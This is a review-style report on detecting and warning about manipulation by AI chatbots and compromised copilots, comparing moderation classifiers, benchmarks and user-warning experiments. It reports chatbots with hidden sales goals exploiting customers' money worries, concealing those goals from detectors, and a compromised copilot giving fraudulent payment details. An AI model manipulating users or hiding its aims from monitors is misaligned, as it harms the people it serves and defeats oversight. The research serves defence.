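Suppose a compromised copilot tells a clerk that their account will close at five o'clock unless they confirm their password through a link. The company's software holds the reply and sends it to the moderation model, usually with the clerk's question. The model applies a policy it learned in training or one the company supplies with each request, and returns a score, such as 0.83 for fraud. If the score is above the company's chosen threshold, the software blocks the reply, has a model rewrite it, or delivers it with a flag for the user or a reviewer.

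Some moderation models write "safe" or "unsafe" instead of giving a number, but developers can still get a score from them. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes calculating this score as the probability that the first word of the model's answer is "unsafe".

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful replies but raises the false alarm rate, the share of harmless replies that the model flags. This trade-off is steeper for some models than for others. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, tested their own classifier, Iris, and several others on 4,338 replies, of which 1,040 were harmful. With the false alarm rate limited to 10%, Iris caught 97.5% of the harmful replies and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 67.4%. With a 5% limit, they caught 93.2% and 35.4%. The OpenAI model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so many harmless replies score as high as harmful ones, and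 raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the model miss more harmful replies.

The comparison favours Iris, because its developers had trained it on the policy that most of the other models received in their instructions. But the comparison still shows that a company can't assume it can tune a model to the number of alerts its reviewers can handle.

Ovalle and colleagues designed Iris to review logged conversations, so it could reveal a run of fake password warnings only after some clerks had clicked. Llama Guard models can screen the user's message, the reply or both. In some of Meta's internal tests, screening the user's message prevented more violations than screening the reply. Screening the user's message wouldn't help against a compromised agent, though, because the user's question is harmless.

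### Which tools cover manipulation

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists 14 categories of harm, from violent crimes to false information about elections, and none covers manipulating the user. Fraud comes under non-violent crimes, but that category is for replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crimes. This wording describes a chatbot that helps its user cheat someone else, not one whose reply cheats the user, as in the invoice fraud.

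Iris has much the same gap. Its policy mentions manipulation only under abuse and coercive control, where it covers replies that might help one person manipulate another. Its fraud category covers material such as usable scam scripts. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI Moderation*, OpenAI's moderation service has 13 categories, which cover hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit activity, but not manipulation or deception.

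NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) looks better suited to detecting manipulation because its 23 categories include separate ones for "Manipulation" and "Fraud/Deception", but the standard instructions name these categories without defining them. NVIDIA's published scores are for whole test sets, so they don't show how well the model detects manipulation.

A second approach is to let the company write the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reads the developer's policy each time it classifies content, and the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* invites developers to supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds. Such a model can cover manipulation if the policy defines it well. OpenAI has published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), but a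 company worried about compromised agents would probably have to write its own. The two approaches overlap, since Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions, and NVIDIA's model also accepts new categories.

| Tool | Source of the policy | Coverage of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Fixed list, with editable descriptions | None by default |
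| OpenAI moderation service | Fixed list | None |
| Iris Content Guard | Fixed list, learned in training | Only as help for someone who controls another person |
| NVIDIA safety guard | List of 23, open to additions | A named category, with no separate test result |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Written by the company | Whatever the company defines |
| Comparison with a trusted record | The record itself | False facts that the record contains |

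A model can misapply even a good policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 artificial conversations and asked which of a policy's rules each conversation had broken. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b found exactly the right set of rules in 38.6% of cases when every rule stood alone, but in only 2.0% when exceptions and conditions were added. GPT-5.5, a much more capable general-purpose model, did so in 54.0% and 35.3% of cases, respectively.

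This measure is strict because a typical conversation broke five or six rules, and missing one counted as failure. A company that only wants to know whether a reply is manipulative has an easier task. The researchers also got much better results by asking about one rule at a time and supplying the related rules, which raised the figure for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. A short policy on manipulation, checked separately, should therefore work better than another paragraph in a long rulebook, though it needs extra model calls.

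In SafePyramid, models often matched words in the conversation to words in a rule without checking who was making the claim. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes attributed a statement to the chatbot when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. A copilot that warns a clerk about a fake password message has to describe that message, and a moderation model that makes this error could mistake the warning for the scam.

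### From film dialogue to chatbots

Researchers first studied the detection of manipulation in conversations between people. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 film dialogues and labelled the techniques that characters used and the weaknesses they exploited. Language models had trouble recognising the manipulation, and extra training on existing datasets about mental health and toxic language didn't solve the problem.

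Film characters also don't talk like most people, so *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) used reality shows, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) used 5,000 dialogues from web videos. These sources are closer to everyday speech, but training a detector on quarrels and interviews gives it few examples of a polite assistant recommending the wrong hotel.

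*DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 chatbot models with 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and used another model to judge the replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that DarkBench found such behaviour in roughly half of the conversations. Since the prompts were meant to provoke it, that figure is a poor guide to how often people meet it in ordinary use. *CogManip* (2026) extended this kind of testing to conversations of several turns, with a language model playing the user. Both benchmarks mainly measure how chatbots behave, which leaves open how well a moderation model would detect that behaviour.

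### Two tests with very different results

Two studies of warning systems needed a detector that could read a live conversation, and one had far more success than the other.

DISARM is an interface that points out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives to users. Smith and colleagues ran a pilot on detecting these, in which two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and a language model labelled the same ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.352 to 0.486 between the two researchers. Between the model and the researchers it was 0.010 to 0.106, barely better than chance.

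The team abandoned the detector and instead had the manipulative agent record its planned tactic before writing each reply. This was a sensible way to test the warnings separately from the detector, but a company facing a real attack won't have such a record.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested nine freely available models for their warning system, AI Watchdog, and chose Llama-3.3-70B. Its decisions agreed with the experiment's script on 92% of 90 replies from trial conversations. With real participants, agreement fell to about 80%.

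Some drop was likely, because the best of nine scores on a small test is partly luck, and participants took the conversations in directions that the trials hadn't covered. Most of the drop came from false alarms. Judging by the trial figures, the model wrongly flagged 5 of 60 neutral replies, or 8%. In the group that used the chatbot without warnings, the model wrongly flagged 27%.

Even so, the results in use correspond to a kappa of about 0.56, far above anything the model achieved in the DISARM pilot. This is most likely because AI Watchdog's task was easier. It had five broad categories, and the chatbot was instructed to display each one plainly. To show bias towards a brand, for example, the chatbot described its favoured option warmly in two or three sentences and gave the alternative one flat sentence. The detector's definition of brand bias closely matched this pattern, with several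 sentences about one option and a single sentence about the other.

DISARM's agent could use all the tactics and hidden aims in PUPPET, used at most one tactic per reply, and eased off when the user resisted. Many of its tactics resemble ordinary conversation. Encouragement can be kindness or flattery, and mentioning a deadline can be useful information or pressure. People also found this manipulation harder to identify, and the DISARM annotators agreed with each other much less than the two human coders in the AI Watchdog study, who reached a kappa of 0.78 on whether a reply contained manipulation.

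The studies also used different models and labels, so they can't show exactly how much the subtlety of the tactics contributed. But a careful attacker would choose tactics more like DISARM's.

### Detectors trained for the task

The detectors in both studies worked from instructions alone. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on examples helps. It studied company chatbots that push a product by exploiting something the customer has revealed. In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the chatbot recommends the refund every time. When the airline tells it to promote the voucher, it cites the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

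To build a dataset of 619,600 replies, the researchers asked each of 15 models to recommend one of two options in everyday situations. They then gave the model a hidden goal of promoting the other option. Fourteen models promoted that option, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do it. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever complied.

In the hardest test, the detectors had to distinguish pushes that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The test replies were split evenly between the two, so guessing would score 50%.

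| Detector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small general-purpose models, instructions only | 52–53% |
| Larger commercial models, instructions only | 62% |
| Simple word statistics | 64% |
| Best trained detector, reply alone | 79% |
| Best trained detector, customer's message and reply | 83% |

The figure for the commercial models covers only chatbots that were not told to hide their goal. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), an earlier test of excessive flattery, found a broadly similar pattern. The best of the trained detectors averaged 70.1%, and models working from instructions often did little better than chance.

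A company that screens an agent's replies without the customer's messages discards useful evidence, because the same reply can be fair to one person and exploitative to another. Offering monthly payments, for example, may be convenient for someone who is comfortably off but put pressure on someone who has just said they are broke. Jiang and colleagues replaced the sentence that revealed the customer's situation with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now", and collected 4,226 replies whose correct label changed. On these replies, a detector given only the reply did no better than chance, while one also given the customer's message was right 96.1% of the time.

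The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the detectors work. Two language models labeled the replies, and the tests used only those on which both agreed, which removed many of the doubtful cases. The conversations were also artificial, and each had only one exchange.

Trained detectors worked well on replies from unfamiliar chatbots, but less well on unfamiliar weaknesses. AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen exploitative reply above an ordinary one, was 73.0% for a weakness missing from the training examples, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained on the same number of replies covering all four weaknesses. The detectors also missed more exploitation when the customer really was vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and manipulative sentences often use the same words.

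An auditor may also want to know whether the company told its chatbot to push an option, since models sometimes do so unprompted. Detectors trained on examples of open sales goals could usually tell. When the company told its chatbot to hide the goal, their AUROC fell to 61.2% for the kinds of chatbot used in training and 53.3% for other kinds, where 50% is guessing. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training raised the detectors' AUROC for other kinds of chatbot from 53.3% to 84.3%.

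The detectors found the exploitation about as well after the goal was hidden as before, so a detector may be able to protect a customer without establishing who is to blame. Defences that do well against fixed attacks generally do worse once attackers adapt to them, and Meta warns that adaptive attacks may also get past Llama Guard 4.

### How many alerts would be right

As with role monitors, false alarms outnumber correct ones when manipulation is rare, and it is probably much rarer in ordinary work than in test sets. AI Watchdog's results show how large the difference can be.

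The script called for manipulation in 10 of the 28 replies each participant saw and left the other 18 neutral. In the group that received no warnings, the detector ran silently. It caught an average of 8.77 of the 10 replies scripted to manipulate (about 88%) and wrongly flagged 4.83 of the 18 neutral ones (about 27%). About 64% of its 13.6 flags per person were correct.

More generally, if *p* is the share of replies that are manipulative, *h* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the false alarm rate, then

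share of alerts that are right = (*p* × *h*) ÷ (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

In the study, the share of manipulative replies, *p*, was 10/28, or about 36%. Suppose instead that one reply in 1,000 is manipulative. Among a million replies, the detector would catch about 877 of the 1,000 manipulative ones and wrongly flag about 268,000 of the rest. Only about 0.3% of its alerts would be correct, so a reviewer would have to check about 300 alerts, on average, to find one manipulative reply.

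The chatbot did not always follow its script. When two researchers checked a sample of replies without seeing the script, each found manipulation in 88% of the replies that were supposed to contain it and in 2% of those that were not. Some of the detector's misses may therefore have been replies that contained no manipulation. But unscripted manipulation can't explain many of the 4.83 false alarms per person, because 2% of 18 neutral replies is less than half a reply. At this false alarm rate, only about 0.4% of the detector's alerts would be correct even if it caught every manipulative reply.

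Even a better detector could raise mostly false alarms. If a detector matched Iris's results on other harms, catching 93.2% of manipulative replies with a 5% false alarm rate, only about 1.8% of its alerts would be correct. AI Watchdog's detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 27% to about 0.09%, or roughly one harmless reply in 1,100, for half of its alerts to be correct.

A company can also increase the share of alerts that are correct by screening only replies that could do serious damage, such as those with payment details or a link to a login page. If one in 50 of those replies were manipulative, about 6% of alerts would be correct at AI Watchdog's rates and about 28% at Iris's. That might be good enough if a person quickly checks each alert, but blocking every flagged reply would still stop far more honest replies than manipulative ones.

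### Why a wrong account number gets through

All of these detectors depend on a difference in wording. A fake password warning has urgency and a link, and an exploitative sales pitch mentions the customer's troubles. In the invoice fraud, there may be no such difference. Compare two replies:

- "Please pay invoice 4471 to account 31926819."
- "Please pay invoice 4471 to account 31926891."

One number belongs to the supplier and the other to a thief. The clerk's question is the same in both cases, so giving the detector the question too doesn't help. If a detector has no information about which number is right, it will flag false numbers at the same rate as true ones, whatever its threshold. In the formula above, *h* then equals *f*, and the share of alerts that are right is *p*, the same as if the company picked replies at random.

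Better training can't fix this, because the text doesn't contain the necessary information. Meta acknowledges a similar limit for defamation, intellectual property and elections, which may require factual, up-to-date knowledge to judge. It recommends more complex systems where accuracy in these categories is important.

The vendor-list check suggested earlier for payments supplies the missing fact, and ordinary software can run it on the reply before the clerk sees it. The check has no score or threshold to choose. False alarms come from ordinary causes, such as a supplier with two accounts or an outdated entry, and a clerk can settle most of them quickly.

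Finding the claim to check is the harder part. A copilot might write "use the same account as on the latest invoice", which contains no number. Requiring the copilot to put payment details in a fixed field, and holding any payment instruction that leaves the field empty, would solve most of this problem.

Records help much less when an agent manipulates people through its advice. A list can't show that a refund suits a particular customer better than a voucher, so a trained detector may be the best tool available for such cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms that host companies' chatbots could require each company to register its commercial goals. An auditor could then look up whether a shop had told its assistant to promote the voucher, instead of guessing from the conversation. This would work if shops registered their goals honestly, but it wouldn't reveal the goals of an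 intruder.

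## Experiments on warning users during a conversation

A company can deliver a suspect reply with a warning instead of blocking it, and let the user decide. A false alarm then does less damage, but the warning protects only people who act on it. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much such warnings change what people believe and choose.

### Explaining the chatbot's tactics

In the main test of DISARM, Smith and colleagues had 488 people in the US seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, adapted from the one in Shen and colleagues' study. Of these, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 talked to the same chatbot with DISARM's warnings. After the chatbot's third reply, the warned group saw a notice in the middle of the screen saying that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure it had just used. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative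 reply. Anyone who clicked on a tagged reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic might be affecting them and what aim it might serve.

Participants again rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Belief moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. The true difference is probably between about 8 and 16 points. Some of the movement in both groups may have been unrelated to the chatbot, because the researchers offered people the topics they had rated lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. That can't explain the gap between the groups, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

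The warnings did not affect people's confidence, which rose by about 11 points in both groups. But the warned group thought worse of the chatbot, rating its good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Their intention to act on its advice also fell, but by less than their opinion of its ethics and motives.

Smith and colleagues also classified the 1,927 messages that the warned group sent. People showed no resistance in 40.5% of them, disputed the content of the advice in 28.4%, and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. These figures cover whole conversations, which averaged about eight messages, including three sent before the notice appeared, so the 40.5% is not the share of warnings that people ignored. The researchers did not classify the other group's messages, so it is unclear how much the warnings increased resistance. People who resisted less moved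 further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28), but this may be because people who were already hard to persuade argued more.

The main limitation is that the warnings drew on the plan the chatbot recorded before each reply, which no real detector could access. The 12-point difference is therefore an estimate of the effect of nearly perfect warnings. Every participant also faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how the same interface would affect someone using an honest chatbot.

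### Warnings from a second model

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested warnings without this advantage. They asked 120 people to make four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which files to let a coding agent open, which strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker model that read the conversation and privately advised the user when it suspected manipulation. The warden could not see the first model's reasoning or block its messages.

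The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the decisions. In the hiring decision it was 19 points, which could be due to chance.

A warning system can evidently help without access to the agent's plan, at least when users can check the agent's advice against other information. Participants could see the candidates' profiles and the funds' odds. However, the warden also suggested how to respond, so some people may have followed its suggestions instead of reconsidering the choice. Wachowiak and colleagues could not separate the effect of these suggestions from the effect of being alerted, or of simply having a warden present.

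### A warning that users can dismiss

In their AI Watchdog experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared several kinds of help among 150 people, split into five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then research a presentation on social media. Participants made a choice after each of the chatbot's ten scripted manipulative replies.

Two groups had a cartoon dog beside the chat. When the detector flagged possible manipulation, the dog barked and displayed the type of manipulation and a question about the reply. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type an answer before continuing. Another two groups got no warnings during the chat but read a briefing on five types of manipulation before they started, and one of these groups also had to write an example. The last group had no help.

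| Help given | Manipulative recommendations followed | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, the true reduction is probably between about 8 and 28 points.

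The ranking of the four designs is much less certain. The dismissable warning did about 9 points better than the one that required a reply, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be from slightly below zero to about 20 points. The dismissable warning's lead over the briefings was even smaller. Both briefings came with a drop of about 12 points from the group without help, which would be worthwhile if real. The experiment was too small to reliably confirm a drop of that size, so it doesn't show that briefings fail.

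Lower compliance could also mean that participants declined more suggestions of every kind. For eight of the ten manipulative replies, participants either accepted or declined a suggestion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report how often each group declined harmless suggestions. They also counted unanswered questions as refusals, and participants didn't answer 54 of the 300 questions at the end of the two tasks.

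The choice of hotel is better evidence. The chatbot praised the hotel with the lower rating and higher price. Half the people without help chose it over a named alternative, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning. Participants had to choose one of the two, so declining more often can't explain the difference.

### Better choices without recognition

Across the five groups, 80% of participants did not flag any manipulative replies. Participants with the dismissable warning made different choices but were no more likely to say afterwards that the chatbot had been manipulative. They rated the presence of manipulation at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.5 in the group without help.

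Someone who hears the dog bark might look at the two hotels' ratings again and pick the better one without ever deciding that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a simple warning works because people process it quickly and almost automatically, whereas writing a reply takes their attention away from the chatbot's message. They did not measure attention, so this explanation is a guess.

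The flagging figures may also understate what people noticed, because participants had little reason to flag a reply themselves once the dog had barked at it. This could partly explain why the two groups with the dog flagged less than the two with a briefing, but not why awareness was no higher in the survey afterwards.

People can also recognise manipulation without making better judgments. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five earlier studies, with 7,286 people in total, in which Pennycook and colleagues (2024) taught participants about emotional manipulation. The participants became better at identifying it but no better at telling true claims from false ones, unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. A company testing a warning should therefore compare what people choose with and without the warning, because the number of people who report manipulation could overstate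 or understate how useful the warning is.

### Forced reflection

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the warning with a written reply to work best. They based this on research on "cognitive forcing", which means making people stop and think before they can accept an AI's answer. For example, a system might withhold its recommendation until the user has committed to their own answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A gentler version shows users only part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 who corrected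 short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that full explanations worked better.

Forced reflection also failed in a study by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026), which Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise. The study tested three forms of it on 373 people who were judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with help from a biased AI. None of the three reduced the influence of the AI's bias, and the failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. If that pattern is general, forced reflection mostly helps people who were inclined to reflect anyway. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites some work in which forced reflection made automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution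 Plans* (2026) describes stricter forms as improving decisions but making systems less pleasant to use.

The AI Watchdog version differed from the successful ones in ways that may matter. Participants wrote their reply after reading the manipulative recommendation, when it could already have influenced them. They also had to write replies often, because the detector raised about 13 alerts per person in that group. The researchers set no minimum length and did not check the content, so a participant could type a single word.

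A different form might suit the invoice fraud better. Once per payment, the copilot's software could ask the clerk to enter the account number from the vendor list before it shows its own answer. This would make the clerk stop and think, and would also give them a number to compare with the copilot's. Nobody has tested this design on a compromised agent, but something similar protected some of the programmers in Oh and colleagues' study, who had looked for a solution before consulting the tool.

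### Briefing people in advance

Larger experiments give more encouraging results for advance warnings than AI Watchdog did. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two studies in which 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. Across both studies combined, the warnings cut the change in attitudes by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%.

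The effect was smaller in absolute terms, about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots had not moved people very far to begin with. In the second study, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure among 1,500 adults in the UK. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points when people saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points when they saw a prominent label saying they were talking to an AI. It moved attitudes by only 6.3 points when people saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

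The plain label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group knew this, including those who saw no label. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. The result suggests that this rule will do little to reduce a chatbot's influence, though it may serve other purposes.

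Disclosing a chatbot's purpose works only if whoever runs the chatbot knows that purpose and reports it truthfully, so it can't protect a clerk from an intruder. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand used is more practical against an unknown attacker because it doesn't require anyone to have discovered the attack.

Such a warning can only help people who read it. In HAT-Lab, only about a quarter of participants noticed the one-time disclaimer, whereas almost everyone who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label remembered it. Both political experiments also measured attitudes shortly after the warning. An employee who reads a similar paragraph during induction may not think of it when an invoice arrives six months later.

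Training could have a more lasting effect, but there is little evidence yet. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who acted out how a language model learns were less likely to be persuaded by AI afterwards. Changes in how much they said they knew about AI or trusted it did not explain the improvement, another sign that self-reports can miss a change in behaviour.

### False alarms and distrust

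Only the warden experiment measured how warnings affect decisions made with an honest assistant. Participants with a warden made the right decision with an honest AI 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. The warden too often misclassified ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering in the hiring task, and it treated honest advice about the best average return as possibly manipulative in the investing task.

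The warden prevented 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and caused 8.6 in every 100 honest ones. If all bad decisions were equally harmful, it would prevent more harm than it caused only when more than about one conversation in five was manipulative. If only one in 1,000 was manipulative, it would cause about 245 bad decisions for each one it prevented.

But heeding a false alarm and missing a real attack rarely do equal harm. In the file-access task, people who heeded a false alarm usually offered the coding agent a single file instead of a whole folder, which did little harm. A clerk who heeds a false alarm about an account number loses a few minutes on the phone, while one who misses a real attack may lose the whole payment. Warnings therefore make most sense for decisions that are easy to check and where a mistake would do serious harm. They make less sense for everyday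 advice, where a false alarm can put someone off a good recommendation without anyone finding out.

Warnings don't seem to reduce people's trust in AI in general by much. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in overall trust. In the DISARM experiment, trust in AI assistants fell in both groups, but participants gave their final ratings after learning that the researchers had deliberately made the chatbot manipulative. The warned group's trust fell further on only one of four questions, the one about whether assistants have their users' best interests in mind. Trust surveys can miss excessive caution, though. Participants with a warden made worse decisions with an honest AI, whether or not their general opinion of AI had changed.

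### Habituation and false reassurance

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which researchers call habituation. In the group with dismissable warnings, AI Watchdog wrongly flagged about 23% of the neutral replies. At that rate, someone who reads 28 neutral replies a day would get about six false alarms daily. If one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, they would get a correct alarm roughly once every six weeks. By then, many people would have started ignoring the warnings or turned AI Watchdog off.

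None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure this, since each took place in a single session. The AI Watchdog tasks and surveys took 30 to 40 minutes. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command later in a session, which gives some idea of what longer experiments might find.

Research on computer security warnings, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, offers partial remedies. Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, and people are less likely to ignore a warning that appears between tasks than one that interrupts a task. Temporarily blocking a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Smith and colleagues applied similar reasoning to DISARM. After 12 trial users found repeated warnings burdensome, they kept one compulsory notice and made the later explanations optional.

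A warning system can also make people less careful when it gives no warning. Li and colleagues found that people who missed an attack despite HAT-Lab's stronger warnings often trusted AI more afterwards. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that alerts users to manipulation but makes it seem safe to keep talking. They suggest that the interface should help users leave the conversation or switch to another source in serious cases.

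The experiments provide little evidence of how large this effect is. DISARM's warnings were based on the chatbot's plan, so users didn't encounter ordinary detection failures. AI Watchdog's detector missed about one in eight manipulative replies in the group with dismissable warnings. Comparing the choices people made after those replies with the choices of people without AI Watchdog would show whether the lack of a warning reassured users, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

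The invoice fraud is likely to produce false reassurance. A detector that reads only the conversation can't recognise the wrong account number, so the clerk would see a calm dog beside the attacker's bank details. A company could avoid this by having the vendor-list check trigger the warning instead of the detector.
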